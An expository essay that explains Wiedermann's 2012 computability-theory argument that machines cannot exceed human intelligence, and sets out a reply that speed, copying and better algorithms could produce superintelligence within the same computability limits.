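# Wiedermann's computability argument against superintelligence, and the reply from speed and scale

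## The paper, its target and the terms it uses

*A Computability Argument Against Superintelligence* is a 2012 paper by the Czech computer scientist Jiří Wiedermann. He argues that no machine will reach intelligence above the human level, because humans and machines share the same limits on what they can compute. He draws on computability theory, the branch of mathematical logic that separates the problems a mechanical procedure can solve from those that none can. How strong the argument is depends on what "above the human level" means, and on the difference between a problem that no machine can solve and one that takes a very long time to solve.

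### Wiedermann and the history of the paper

Wiedermann was born in Ostrava in 1948, studied at Comenius University in Bratislava and joined the Institute of Computer Science of the Czech Academy of Sciences in Prague in 1993, according to the Learned Society of the Czech Republic's *Wiedermann Jiří* (2010). His fields include computational complexity and non-standard models of computation, and he became a full professor at Charles University in 2004. He directed the Institute of Computer Science from 2000 to 2012, according to *Jiří Wiedermann*, a profile from CEVAST, a research centre on values in science and technology. For about a decade before the 2012 paper, he and the Dutch computer scientist Jan van Leeuwen had worked on mathematical models of machines that interact with their surroundings and change over time. The paper applies that work to minds.

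The argument went through earlier versions. Nývltová (2013), in *Soupis publikovaných prací pana prof. RNDr. Jiřího Wiedermanna, DrSc*, a bibliography that the institute's library prepared for his 65th birthday, lists a two-page paper on the computing power of artificial general intelligence at a conference in Lugano in March 2010. A seven-page paper followed at AISB'11, a British convention on artificial intelligence, in York in April 2011 (pages 73–79 of the volume on computing and philosophy). Its title played on that of a well-known book by Ray Kurzweil: the singularity "might indeed be near", while "the next interesting level of intelligence is too far". The full version came out in the journal *Cognitive Computation*, volume 4, issue 3, pages 236–245, with a note that identifies the York paper as the preliminary version. In November 2012 Wiedermann went back to the subject at a conference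 in Pilsen, with a paper called *Is There Something Beyond AI?*

### Kurzweil and Penrose

Wiedermann took his paper's epigraph from *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), by the American inventor and author Kurzweil. In that passage, Kurzweil accepts that physics limits computation but thinks the limits are very far off. He estimates that exponential growth could continue until non-biological intelligence is trillions of trillions of times more powerful than all of present civilization, including its computers. Wiedermann uses "the Singularity" to mean the moment when non-biological intelligence reaches and passes the human level. Scientific American's *In the Year 9595*, which describes a conference of Kurzweil's followers in New York in October 2011, gives Kurzweil's date for the Singularity as 2045 and his measure of it as a billion times the intelligence of all humanity.

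Some of Kurzweil's critics doubted his timetable. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson, in *The Singularity Is Far*, allowed that people might build superintelligent AIs within a century but thought this less likely than Kurzweil's readers commonly supposed. Wiedermann was willing to grant the growth in computing power and even the arrival of human-level machines. But Kurzweil's language suggests an ordered series of intelligence levels, with the human level somewhere in the middle, and Wiedermann asked whether any amount of extra computing power would raise a machine from that level to the next.

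In *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), the British mathematical physicist Roger Penrose argued that human thought can do things that no Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can do. If he is right, a machine would need super-Turing power, the ability to solve problems that no Turing machine can, just to equal the human mind. Wiedermann agreed with Penrose that the classical Turing machine is a poor model of a mind, but for a different reason. His reason was that minds receive new input as they go along, and they develop, while a classical Turing machine gets its whole input at the start and keeps the same rules throughout. Unlike Penrose, Wiedermann assumes that thinking is computation.

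### Turing machines and the halting problem

Alan Turing described his machine in 1936. It has an unlimited tape of squares, each holding one symbol, and a head that reads one square at a time. The machine is always in one of a finite number of states. For every combination of state and symbol, a fixed table of rules determines what the head writes, whether it moves left or right, and which state comes next. The machine stops when it enters an extra state called "halt".

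A machine with two states, A and B, and two symbols, 0 (blank) and 1, needs only four rules:

- In state A on a 0: write 1, move right, go to B.
- In state A on a 1: leave the 1, move left, go to B.
- In state B on a 0: write 1, move left, go to A.
- In state B on a 1: leave the 1, move right, halt.

When started in state A on a blank tape, this machine halts after six steps and leaves four 1s on the tape. Machines with larger tables can do arithmetic, sort lists or imitate any other Turing machine whose table is written on the tape. An ordinary computer can't solve any problem that a Turing machine can't. According to the Church–Turing thesis, anything a person can work out by following fixed rules can also be worked out by some Turing machine. It has no proof, since "following fixed rules" is an informal idea, but logicians have proposed many precise versions of that idea, and all of them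 turned out to cover the same problems.

A problem is *computable* if some Turing machine solves it for every input and always finishes, however long it takes. A "problem" here is a whole family of questions, usually an infinite one, such as "is n a prime number?" for every n. Any single yes-or-no question is trivially computable, because either a machine that prints "yes" or a machine that prints "no" answers it correctly, even if nobody knows which. So a proof that a problem is uncomputable rules out any one method that works for every question in the family, but it never shows that a particular question is beyond a given person or machine.

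The halting problem is to decide, for any program and any input, whether the program ever stops. It is the most famous uncomputable problem, and a solution would be very useful. For example, it is easy to write a program that checks each even number above 2 in turn and stops if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Anyone who knew whether this program ever stops would know whether Goldbach's conjecture is true.

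Turing's result has a short proof by contradiction, given here in its usual modern form. Suppose that a program H solves the halting problem. Given the text of any program P and an input x, H always finishes and correctly outputs "halts" or "runs forever". Then we could use H to build another program, D. Given the text of a program P, D uses H to find out whether P halts when its input is its own text. D then loops forever if H outputs "halts", and stops if H outputs "runs forever".

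Suppose D is run on its own text. If D halts, then H must have output "halts", which makes D loop. If D runs forever, then H must have output "runs forever", which makes D stop. Both cases are contradictory, so H cannot exist. The proof does not depend on H's speed, its memory or its programmer's ingenuity, so a faster computer cannot make H possible.

Penrose's argument uses almost the same construction. Let H now be a program that never gives a wrong answer but sometimes gives none. When D runs on its own text, H cannot output "halts", because D would then loop forever and H would be wrong. H also cannot output "runs forever", because D would then halt. So H never produces an answer, and D, which waits for one, never halts. A mathematician who trusts H can see that D runs forever, although H will never output that answer. Penrose concluded that mathematicians do not discover truths by any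 procedure that they could know to be reliable.

The argument's weak point is its assumption that the mathematician can trust H, since the extra insight depends on knowing that H makes no mistakes. If human reasoning follows a procedure that is too complicated for anyone to check, or that occasionally errs, people can't know that it makes no mistakes, and the argument gives them no advantage over a machine.

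### The arithmetical hierarchy

Some uncomputable problems are harder than others. Logicians rank them in the arithmetical hierarchy by how many times "there exists" and "for all" must alternate in stating them. Wiedermann places human intelligence no higher than the class Σ2 in this hierarchy.

The class Σ1 contains the problems of the form "there exists a number t such that a certain check succeeds", where the check is computable. The halting problem is in Σ1 because a program halts if there exists a t such that it has stopped after t steps, and one can check any given t by running the program for t steps. Trying each t in turn will eventually confirm every "yes" answer to a Σ1 problem, but it may never confirm a "no". For example, a program that is still running after a billion steps could stop at the next one.

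Σ2 adds a "for all" after the "there exists". An example is the statement that a program halts on only finitely many inputs. If the inputs are numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, this means that there exists a number n such that, for all inputs m larger than n and all numbers of steps t, the program has not halted on m after t steps. Here running the program cannot confirm either answer, because a program that has halted on a thousand inputs may halt on no others or on infinitely many more.

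Δ2 lies between these two classes. It contains the problems that a Turing machine could decide if it were given correct answers to the halting problem whenever it needed them. One example is deciding whether program P halts and program Q does not, which takes two such answers. The problem about finitely many inputs is outside Δ2, so even a machine given these answers could not decide it in every case.

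Equivalently, a problem belongs to Δ2 if some ordinary machine, free to change its answer, always settles on the right one after a finite number of changes. For the halting problem, the machine begins with "no", runs the given program, and switches to "yes" if the program stops. Its last answer is always correct, but an observer who sees "no" cannot tell whether it is the last answer.

### Busy beaver numbers

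The Hungarian-American mathematician Tibor Radó turned the halting problem into a question about numbers in 1962. The busy beaver number S(k) is the largest number of steps that any halting two-symbol Turing machine with k states takes when started on a blank tape. The four-rule machine above takes six steps, the most of any halting machine with two states, so S(2) = 6.

S(k) exists for every k because there are only finitely many rule tables to compare. Each of the 2k combinations of state and symbol allows 4(k + 1) instructions (two symbols to write, two directions, and k + 1 next states including "halt"), so there are (4(k + 1))^(2k) tables. That is 20,736 for two states and about 63 trillion for five. The hard part is finding out which of these machines will never halt.

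A machine that computed S(k) for every k would solve the halting problem, in four steps:

1. Take any program and input, and convert them into a two-symbol Turing machine that starts on a blank tape, writes the input and then runs the program. The conversion is routine.
2. Count the states of this machine and call the number k.
3. Compute S(k).
4. Run the machine for S(k) steps. If it has halted by then, the answer is "halts". If it is still going, it has outlasted every k-state machine that ever halts, so the answer is "runs forever".

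Since no machine can solve the halting problem, no machine can compute S(k) for every k. The same argument works with any upper bound on S(k), so no computable function can stay at or above S(k) for every k. Radó proved the stronger result that S eventually exceeds every computable function and stays above it. Exponential growth is computable, as is any growth curve that a forecaster could write as a formula and calculate. S therefore eventually outgrows all such curves, and Wiedermann sets this fact against Kurzweil's forecast. The result concerns the whole infinite sequence, though, and mathematicians can still work out S(k) for individual small values of k.

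### Computability and complexity

Computability theory does not consider how long a computation takes. Computational complexity is the study of how the time or memory needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. It deals with computable problems, many of which need too much time or memory to solve in practice, at least by the obvious method.

Finding the shortest round trip through 30 cities is a computable problem, since a computer can list all the tours and pick the shortest. But there are about 4.4 × 10^30 tours, and a computer that checked a billion of them every second would need about 140 trillion years. A machine a thousand times faster would still need 140 billion years. The Held–Karp algorithm, from 1962, stores the best routes through smaller groups of cities and builds on them. It solves the same problem in roughly a trillion steps, which would take about a quarter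 of an hour at a billion steps per second. The better algorithm saves far more time than the faster machine does, but neither changes which problems are computable.

### Two senses of superintelligence

Most writers on superintelligence have had performance in mind. The British mathematician I. J. Good gave the classic definition in 1965, describing an ultraintelligent machine as one "that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever" (quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*). Designing machines is one of those activities, so Good expected such a machine to design better ones, leading to an "intelligence explosion".

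The philosopher Nick Bostrom's later definition is similar. According to Wilks (2019), it says that a superintelligence would "greatly outperform the best current human minds" in many very general areas of thought. Wilks explains that the word "many" is necessary because computers have long beaten people in narrow domains such as arithmetic and chess.

Neither definition involves computability. A machine could meet both while solving only problems that people could also solve with enough time and paper. Wiedermann instead requires a superintelligence to solve problems that the human mind cannot solve even in principle.

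Wiedermann argues that humans and machines are subject to the same limits of computability, so no machine can be superintelligent in this sense. The reply is that a machine with more speed, more copies of itself and better algorithms could still far outperform people at problems that both can solve in principle, and would then be superintelligent in Good's sense.

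## The mathematical argument: what is proved and what is assumed

Wiedermann's 2012 paper contains four theses and three propositions. A thesis links an informal idea, such as "cognitive system", to a mathematical model, and such a link cannot be proved. Only Proposition 1 is purely about machines. Wiedermann states Propositions 2 and 3 as results about cognitive systems, so they depend on a thesis as well as a proof.

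All of this assumes that thinking is computation. Wiedermann supports the assumption with physicist David Deutsch's 1985 result that a quantum computer can simulate any finite physical system. A Turing machine can simulate a quantum computer, though slowly, so a computer could in principle simulate a person. Wiedermann calls this a proof, but it holds only if the physics it uses correctly describes brains. It would also mean that an ordinary Turing machine can simulate every finite physical system, so any super-Turing power would have to come from something other than a finite physical system.

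### Finite systems

A finite piece of matter has only finitely many distinguishable configurations. Wiedermann cites an estimate by the physicist Seth Lloyd that a kilogram of matter occupying one litre can hold at most about 10^31 bits. Thesis 1 is that any finite cognitive system is computationally equivalent to an interactive finite-state transducer. Wiedermann's earlier paper *Can Cognitive and Intelligent Systems Outperform Turing Machines?* defines this device formally. It has a finite set of states, and at each step it reads one symbol from an input port, sends one to an output port and moves to its next state. It has no tape, so its current state is its only memory. The input can go on forever, and later input can depend on earlier output.

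Thesis 1 is easy to accept, though a single finite cognitive system that no transducer could match would refute it. It is also a very weak claim, because Wiedermann's examples of finite computing devices include cash machines and mobile phones as well as the brain. We therefore can't infer how intelligent something is from the fact that it belongs to this class.

He also sensibly warns against models that are more powerful than the thing they model. A Turing machine can imitate a bacterium, but that doesn't give the bacterium the power of a Turing machine. A brain also lacks a Turing machine's unlimited tape, unless it can grow whenever it needs more room.

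### Evolution and advice

A single transducer has a fixed set of states, so Wiedermann models systems that develop without limit using the *evolving automaton*, an infinite sequence of transducers with a schedule that determines when each one replaces the last. Each transducer keeps some of its predecessor's states, which allows information to pass along the sequence. Only one finite transducer runs at any moment, but there may be no program that generates the whole sequence or the schedule.

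His other model is the *interactive Turing machine with advice*. It has input and output ports, and it keeps its tape contents from one piece of input to the next. It also receives advice, extra strings of symbols that need not be computable. The advice can depend on how many symbols the machine has read, but not on which symbols they were, and its length can grow only polynomially with that number. Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann explain in *The Turing Machine Paradigm in Contemporary Computing* that both restrictions prevent cheating. Advice that depended on the input could contain the answer, and advice of exponential length could list the answers for all 2^n binary inputs of length n.

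Proposition 1 is a theorem that each model can simulate the other. Roughly, advice can give the Turing machine a description of each new transducer when it is needed, and a large enough transducer can reproduce any bounded part of the Turing machine's run. Thesis 2 extends the models to all computational processes, and Thesis 3 states that cognitive systems are computationally equivalent to both models.

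The case for Thesis 3 is that minds interact with their surroundings, develop, and have no fixed stopping time. This is a good reason to want a model with those features, but no reason to think that minds receive uncomputable advice. On this point, Wiedermann's warning about the bacterium applies to his own model.

### How advice solves the halting problem

Suppose we want to know whether a program M halts on an input w, and the two together have length n.

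1. Consider all pairs of a program and an input with total length n. Among the pairs that halt, one runs longest (or ties for longest). The advice for length n is a description of this pair, N.
2. Run M on w and run N, taking one step of each in turn.
3. If M stops no later than N, the answer is "halts".
4. If N stops first, M has outlasted every halting pair of its length, so the answer is "runs forever".

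The four-rule machine in the previous section could serve as this kind of advice for two-state machines on a blank tape, and its six steps would be the time limit.

The longest-running pair exists because there are only finitely many pairs of each length, and its description is about as long as the input. Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann published a proof along these lines in 2000, for the problem of whether a program accepts its own text. Their 2017 paper *Non-Classical Turing Machines* gives the general version. As they remarked there, it does not use interaction, so all of the extra power comes from the advice.

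Wiedermann concludes from this that cognitive systems have super-Turing computational power (Proposition 2). The proof shows that suitable advice exists but gives no way to obtain it, and finding the longest-running program for every length is as hard as the halting problem. Wiedermann says in his conclusions that the proof is non-constructive and that nobody can deliberately use this power to solve a chosen uncomputable problem. In their 2000 paper, van Leeuwen and Wiedermann also accepted that any finite portion of such a computation stays within the scope of standard Turing machines. A human life is finite, so the same limit applies to the computation carried out during it.

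He also offers an answer to Penrose's question of how mathematicians find proofs when no algorithm can settle every theorem. He says they search known results and adapt pieces of them until they can prove the particular theorem at hand, sometimes after generations of work. This is plausible, but an ordinary program can run such a search too, so his account does not support the idea that mathematicians have super-Turing power.

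### Davis's objection and the reply

The American logician Martin Davis criticized "hypercomputation", the study of computation beyond the Turing machine, by arguing that its models produce uncomputable outputs only because they are given uncomputable inputs. In *Why there is no such discipline as hypercomputation*, Davis (2006) pointed out that no finite amount of data can distinguish a computable sequence from an uncomputable one, because an ordinary program can store any finite list of answers and print it. So a device that had answered a million halting questions correctly would still not have demonstrated super-Turing power.

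Wiedermann knew this criticism and, in the earlier paper that defines the transducer, cited Davis and granted that such machines make heavy use of "external non-computational elements". In *Superrecursive Features of Interactive Computation*, the mathematician Mark Burgin (2007) looked for every place where such elements could enter and found five sources of super-Turing power in interacting machines. Three of them fit Davis's description: a machine may be super-Turing already, start with uncomputable information, or interact with something super-Turing.

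The other two are the timing of messages and their placement in a shared memory. Suppose one machine writes 0s and another writes 1s on a common tape. If their relative speeds vary without any computable pattern, the sequence on the tape can be uncomputable. Burgin also proved that when the machines and the control of their interaction are all computable, so is every function they compute. The uncomputable element must be there from the start, as Davis held. An uncomputable sequence may also be useless. Nayebi (2012) argued in *Practical Intractability* that random processes can produce uncomputable sequences but cannot solve the halting problem, because the user cannot control which answers come out.

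The better reply from the interactive side is about what should count as computation. Wiedermann and van Leeuwen argued that the classical notion, a finite process with everything fixed in advance, leaves out interaction, learning and evolution. The Internet runs without a planned end while people keep changing its hardware and software, and a machine with advice can represent that history. But van Leeuwen and Wiedermann had already written that such a model describes the changes only after the fact and does not let anyone solve an undecidable problem given beforehand. So the two sides hardly disagree about what anyone can build. Advice is a reasonable way to describe systems with unpredictable histories, but nothing in the exchange suggests that a mind can decide the halting problem.

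### The hierarchies and the Σ2 bound

Larger amounts of advice allow machines to solve more problems. Proposition 3 is that there are infinitely many infinite hierarchies of cognitive systems, in which each level solves problems that the levels below cannot. Wiedermann adds that many levels correspond approximately to human intelligence and infinitely many lie above it. He needs another argument for this, because the theorem concerns machines with different amounts of advice and doesn't establish where humans fall in the hierarchies. If anything, the theorem counts against a ceiling on intelligence, since the hierarchies have no top.

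He finds it in the *red-green Turing machine*, another model he developed with van Leeuwen. The machine has no halting state, and each of its states is either red or green. A change of colour is called a "mind change". The machine *recognizes* a set if it eventually stays green on every input in the set and on no others. It *accepts* the set if it also eventually stays red on every input outside the set.

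To treat the halting problem, one turns the program's halting state into a green loop and colours every other state red. The machine then turns green and stays green if the program halts, and otherwise stays red forever. It makes at most one mind change, or switch of colour.

The problem of whether a program halts on only finitely many inputs needs more color changes. A red-green machine can run the program on all inputs in parallel, staying green except for a brief flash of red each time the program halts on another input. The flashes eventually end if there are finitely many such inputs and continue forever otherwise, so the machine recognizes the set of programs that halt on only finitely many inputs, but does not accept it. In general, red-green machines recognize exactly the Σ2 problems and accept exactly the Δ2 ones.

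This is a theorem, but in general nobody can read the answers off the machine, because it may still change them. Nayebi quotes Davis making this objection to machines that work by trial and error. Wiedermann and van Leeuwen agree that, so far, nobody can observe an infinite process in finite time.

Thesis 4 is that the power of cognitive systems with human-level intelligence is at most Σ2. Wiedermann's evidence is the red-green result, similar results from other models of endless computation, and Penrose's suggestion that people might be able to decide Σ2 statements. He adds that people need not be able to solve every problem in the class.

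The bound does not follow from the model of the mind in Thesis 3. For any set of whole numbers, the advice for inputs of length n can be a single bit, 1 if n is in the set and 0 if it is not, which is far below the polynomial limit on advice. A machine that reads this bit can decide whether the length of its input belongs to the set. The set can come from any level of the arithmetical hierarchy. For example, if we number all programs, it could contain the numbers of those that halt on all but finitely many inputs, a problem beyond Σ2.

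So if minds were equivalent to machines with arbitrary advice, Σ2 would not bound them. Wiedermann and van Leeuwen's calculation of Σ2 is specifically for machines with the halting advice. Red-green machines get no advice, and Wiedermann notes that they leave out non-uniform evolution, which follows no program. He had used this feature, among others, to argue that classical Turing machines are poor models of minds.

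His description of the class is also loose. He writes that Σ2 contains the computations that are "recursive in the halting problem". It does, but those computations make up only the smaller class Δ2. His example of a Σ2 question is whether some Turing machine decides halting for all machines and inputs. This is a single question, and Turing answered it in 1936 by proving that no such machine exists.

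An upper bound on human power doesn't show that people come near it. Every computable problem is in Σ2, so Thesis 4 would be true even if people could solve only computable problems. In that case, a machine that decided the halting problem would be superintelligent in Wiedermann's sense and still be within the bound.

In his closing remarks, for example, Wiedermann mentions "relativistic" computing as perhaps the only theoretically promising way past the human level. In this thought experiment, a computer orbits a rotating black hole for an infinite time, while an observer who falls in experiences only a finite time and receives a signal if the program halts. Wiedermann and van Leeuwen put the power of such machines at exactly Δ2, which is within the limit Thesis 4 sets for people.

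### The busy beaver step

Wiedermann then asks whether the exponential growth Kurzweil predicts could let computers solve some uncomputable problems by brute force, by running programs and waiting for them to stop. He answers with the busy beaver numbers S(k), where S(k) is the largest number of steps a k-state machine can take before halting. In 2012 mathematicians knew S(k) only up to four states. The longest known run for five states was 47,176,870 steps, which has since turned out to be the exact value of S(5). For six states, the record was more than 10^2879 steps.

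For larger machines he uses a lower bound by Milton Green, who constructed long-running machines for any number of states. For ten states the bound is 3↑↑↑3, in a notation due to the computer scientist Donald Knuth. One arrow is ordinary exponentiation, and each further arrow repeats the operation before it:

- 3↑3 = 3^3 = 27.
- 3↑↑3 = 3^(3^3) = 3^27 = 7,625,597,484,987.
- 3↑↑↑3 = 3↑↑(3↑↑3), a tower of exponents containing 7,625,597,484,987 threes.

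A tower of just four threes is a number with about 3.6 trillion digits. A computer that took one step in its first year and doubled its speed every year would need about 12 trillion years to take that number of steps.

Green's bound is a computable function, so it illustrates how fast S grows but doesn't prove that S outgrows any computable increase in speed. The argument relies on Radó's theorem for that.

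This part of the argument is sound as an objection to brute force. Wiedermann uses it to conclude more broadly that machines may well reach the human level, but that we cannot expect substantial progress to higher "interesting" levels, such as those in the arithmetical hierarchy. However, Radó's theorem does not compare machines with people, who face the same obstacle. It also does not rule out proofs that a particular machine never halts, which can settle a case without waiting for the machine to stop.

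### Wiedermann's conclusions

Wiedermann concludes that machines will not become superintelligent in his sense, because no known principle would let them exceed the limits of computability that apply to people.

A shorter argument reaches the same conclusion without using advice or Σ2. Suppose that a Turing machine can simulate any machine we could build, and that a person with unlimited time, paper and patience can follow the rules of any Turing machine. That person could then solve, in principle, every problem that any machine we build could solve. Both premises are assumptions, one about physics and one about an idealized person, but they are more familiar than Theses 3 and 4. They also make it clear that "in principle" means with unlimited time, paper and patience.

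In the same passage, Wiedermann predicts that future systems will solve problems within human reach "substantially faster and more reliably than humans", because they will use different technology and have a potentially unlimited store of knowledge.

### Language models and Wiedermann's later view

Wiedermann (2015), in *Answering curious questions about artificial intelligence*, again argued that levels of intelligence exist within a large class of models of cognitive systems. Wiedermann and van Leeuwen (2024) applied the theory to large language models in *Large Language Models and the Extended Church-Turing Thesis*, arguing that a fixed language model is computationally equivalent to a finite-state transducer. They assume that the model is deterministic, works with finite precision and does not change while it runs. It then has a finite number of states, however large, so a transducer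 can reproduce its behaviour. Conversely, for any deterministic transducer and any maximum input length, some language model can reproduce the transducer's behaviour on inputs up to that length.

No single fixed model can therefore do everything a Turing machine can, at least without an external memory. By Thesis 1, a finite human brain is also equivalent to a transducer, so it has the same limit.

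Wiedermann and van Leeuwen treat an evolving "lineage" of models differently. In a lineage, a new model takes over whenever the current one runs out of room or its developers update it. They argue that such lineages are equivalent to interactive Turing machines with advice, where the advice is a full description of each new model. They call this power "super-Turing", meaning only that interactive Turing machines without advice cannot simulate lineages, not that lineages can solve undecidable problems. They describe their paper as "pre-formal", and most of its proofs are outlines. Its results put people and language models in the same classes, as expected from the 2012 paper, but those classes are too broad to show which is more capable.

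In their January essay *Artificial Intelligence as a Pathway to Our Future*, Wiedermann and van Leeuwen (2024) discuss "artificial wisdom", a system's ability to apply its knowledge purposefully and ethically in all circumstances. They expect it to "surpass human wisdom in most areas", although they think machines will probably never have human empathy, intuition or conscious experience. They predict that such systems will understand the objective world far better than people do, learn faster and be more creative. They also warn that humans will lose their dominant position among intelligent beings unless someone finds a satisfactory way to align these systems with human values. These predictions don't contradict the 2012 paper, because a machine could fulfil them all without solving any uncomputable problem.

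## The conceptual reply: speed, scale and better algorithms

The reply to Wiedermann accepts his limits but denies that a machine has to cross them to be superintelligent in the usual sense. In full:

1. Humans and machines face the same limits of computability.
2. In the usual sense, a superintelligence is a system that far outperforms the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks.
3. Systems with the same limits of computability can differ enormously in performance, because performance also depends on speed, memory, reliability and method.
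4. Human performance is far below the best possible within those limits.
5. More speed, more copies and better algorithms can take machines far above human performance.
6. So a machine could be superintelligent in the usual sense without solving any uncomputable problem.

Premise 1 is Wiedermann's own. Premise 2 is a definition, close to the one by Bostrom that Wikipedia quotes. Simple examples establish premise 3. Premises 4 and 5 are claims about the world that no theorem settles, and most of the serious objections concern them.

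### The change of meaning

Wiedermann argues that no machine can solve problems that humans can't solve even in principle, and that a superintelligence would have to solve such problems, so no machine will be a superintelligence. The second premise is true by definition if "superintelligence" has Wiedermann's meaning. If it has Good's or Bostrom's, the premise needs an argument, and Wiedermann gives none. Anyone who concludes from his paper that machines will never far surpass people has switched from one meaning to the other. Wiedermann encourages this switch by directing his conclusion against Kurzweil, although he also expects machines to be faster and more reliable than people.

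Neither kind of superintelligence implies the other. If people cannot decide the halting problem, a box that decided it and did nothing else would be superintelligent in Wiedermann's sense, but it couldn't write a letter or diagnose an illness. Conversely, *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) defines the set of superintelligent machines as a subset of the Turing machines, so every member is within the limits of computability.

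A mind may also be able to understand something in principle but not in practice. The writer Gwern Branwen, in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, imagines an ant with billions of years to live and galaxies of notebooks. It could perhaps work out how human civilization functions, but no such ant will ever exist, and most of the understanding would be in the notebooks. People might be in a similar position with a superintelligence. *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) predicts that people will fail to understand some of a superintelligence's explanations, even if they could understand them with infinite time.

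### Chalmers's answer to Bringsjord

The closest published version of the reply is by the philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity* (2012), a response to 26 commentaries on his earlier article. He was answering the philosopher Selmer Bringsjord, not Wiedermann. Bringsjord had argued that Turing-level machines can never create super-Turing ones, and inferred that ordinary AI could never lead to intelligence far above the human level. He also held that people are super-Turing and AI is not, which would keep machines below even the human level. Wiedermann rejects that part, since he thinks people and machines have the same powers, but both men measure intelligence by computational class.

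Chalmers mainly objects to measuring intelligence by computational class. Mice, apes, ordinary people and Einstein may all belong to the Turing-level class, yet they differ enormously in intelligence in the ordinary sense. Bringsjord gave no reason to think that any human is near the top of the class, so it may also include systems far more intelligent than us. The objection applies equally to Wiedermann, whose classes are at least as broad.

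Chalmers had other objections, but they matter less here because the reply to Wiedermann holds even if the limits are shared. For example, the theorem that Turing-level machines cannot create super-Turing ones applies only to a machine using its own resources and digital inputs. If nature contains non-computational processes, an AI that could manipulate them might build a super-Turing device. And if such processes explain human intelligence, engineers might be able to use them too.

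Chalmers thinks it would be extremely surprising if evolution had come close to exhausting what computation can do, but he admits that he has no knockdown argument. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, the AI researcher Marcus Hutter (2012) also finds no good argument that humans are near the upper limit of intelligence. He doubts that we are "near-optimal goal achievers", though he can't rule it out.

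Some tasks do have a low ceiling. No machine, however intelligent, can beat a careful child at tic-tac-toe, because perfect play by both sides is a draw. Chess also has an optimal strategy, but finding it by searching every line of play to the end is infeasible. Hutter also uses a general measure of intelligence, which scores an agent between zero and one by its expected performance across all environments, with more weight on the simpler ones. The agent with the highest possible score, called AIXI, is uncomputable. So on this measure computability does put a ceiling on machine intelligence, but this doesn't establish how far below the ceiling humans are.

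There seems to be no published reply to Wiedermann's paper. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2015), reports the argument in a survey of possible limits on self-improving software but does not rebut it. His *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017) argues that a system need not solve undecidable problems to count as superintelligent, and that there are plenty of solvable problems at every level of difficulty. That would work as a short answer to Wiedermann, but Yampolskiy was responding to the AI researcher Toby Walsh.

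### Speed and copies

John Storrs Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, estimated what a human-level AI could do if it ran 1,000 times as fast as a person. It could read a book in one second, take a college course in 10 minutes, write a well-researched book in two or three hours, and produce a human's lifetime intellectual output in a couple of weeks. The last figure is about right, since a thousandth of a 40-year working life is about 15 days. The reading estimate is too fast, because one second at that speed equals only 17 minutes of human reading. A book that takes a person five hours would take the machine 18 seconds.

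Hall expected cheaper hardware alone to produce this speed-up within ten years of the first human-level AI. That requires computing power per dollar to double every year. If it doubled every two years, the gain after a decade would be only 32-fold, and a 1,000-fold gain would take about 20 years. The delay makes little difference to the reply, which is about what is possible.

Copies multiply the effect of speed. Chalmers considers the case in which human thinking is already close to the best possible algorithm, so that only speed and numbers can improve. He imagines a being that could achieve in one second as much as the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, achieved with hundreds of geniuses over five years. Five years is about 158 million seconds, so this would take hundreds of such minds, each running 158 million times faster than a human one. Chalmers places this being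 at least as far above us as we are above dogs.

The real Manhattan Project also had to enrich uranium and run experiments, and faster thinking wouldn't directly speed up either. Hutter makes the general point that an agent gets fewer observations for each hour of thought if it speeds up and its surroundings don't. We should therefore expect the largest gains in work that needs little new data from outside, such as mathematics and programming. Hutter also sees no clear tendency for decisions to get better as more individuals take part. An ant colony seems more intelligent than an ant, but it's not obvious how far that scales.

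Unlike human groups, software can easily be copied. *Complexity no Bar to AI* uses champion Go players as an example. Producing another human champion takes a search through millions of children and at least 15 years of training, while running another copy of AlphaZero, a program that taught itself Go, takes only a second computer.

### Better algorithms

Suppose a computer has a budget of 2^50 steps, about 13 days of work at a billion steps per second. A method that needs 2^n steps for a problem of size n can handle problems up to n = 50. A computer about a million times faster (2^20 times) could run 2^70 steps in the same time, which adds only 20 to n. A method that needs 1.3^n steps reaches n = 132 on the original computer.

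| Steps needed | Largest n with 2^50 steps | Largest n with 2^70 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 2^n | 50 | 70 |
| 1.3^n | 132 | 184 |
| n^3 | about 104,000 | about 10.6 million |

Extra speed helps little with the first two methods, but with the n^3 method the faster computer handles problems about 100 times larger.

Such improvements have been made for 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false for n variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three of the variables. Trying every choice takes about 2^n steps, but in 2011 the computer scientist Timon Hertli proved that a randomized method needs only about 1.31^n.

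Practical gains can be larger than the worst-case figures suggest. Finding the shortest round trip through 30 cities by listing every tour is already hopeless, but Branwen notes that programs have found exact solutions for as many as 85,900 cities. By 2007 they had found a tour of 1,904,711 cities that was within 0.05% of the shortest possible length.

### The objection from hard problems

Some problems may have no fast method of solution. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that an algorithm can solve in a number of steps bounded by a polynomial in the size of the input, such as n^3. NP contains those for which an algorithm can check a proposed solution that quickly. A fast method for any one of the hardest problems in NP, the NP-complete ones, would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Most complexity theorists believe that P ≠ NP, which would mean that no such method exists,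 but nobody has proved it.

Chalmers had argued that people could go beyond human-level AI if they built it by an "extendible method", one that is easy to improve. The AI researcher Drew McDermott replied that no method is extendible if P ≠ NP. In his formal version, each improved program had to solve, in polynomial time, every problem up to a growing size in an NP-complete class. In *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import*, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon agreed that P ≠ NP is probably true, but answered that an intelligence explosion does not require solving NP-complete problems efficiently. A program would only have to improve itself until it vastly outperformed humans, who can't solve those problems efficiently either. Muehlhauser later reported that McDermott had accepted this answer, though it did not address McDermott's other doubts about how far an extendible method would extend.

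Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, made a broader version of the objection. He wrote that even exponential growth in computing power cannot keep up with problems whose need for computation grows faster still, and that "no amount of growth in performance will make undecidable problems decidable". He acknowledged that much of complexity theory is about the worst case and that AI mostly relies on heuristics, rules of thumb that often work, but he thought there are limits to how good heuristics can get. He was arguing against runaway growth, however, and said explicitly that he was not predicting that AI would fall short of superhuman intelligence, which he expected in 30 or 40 years.

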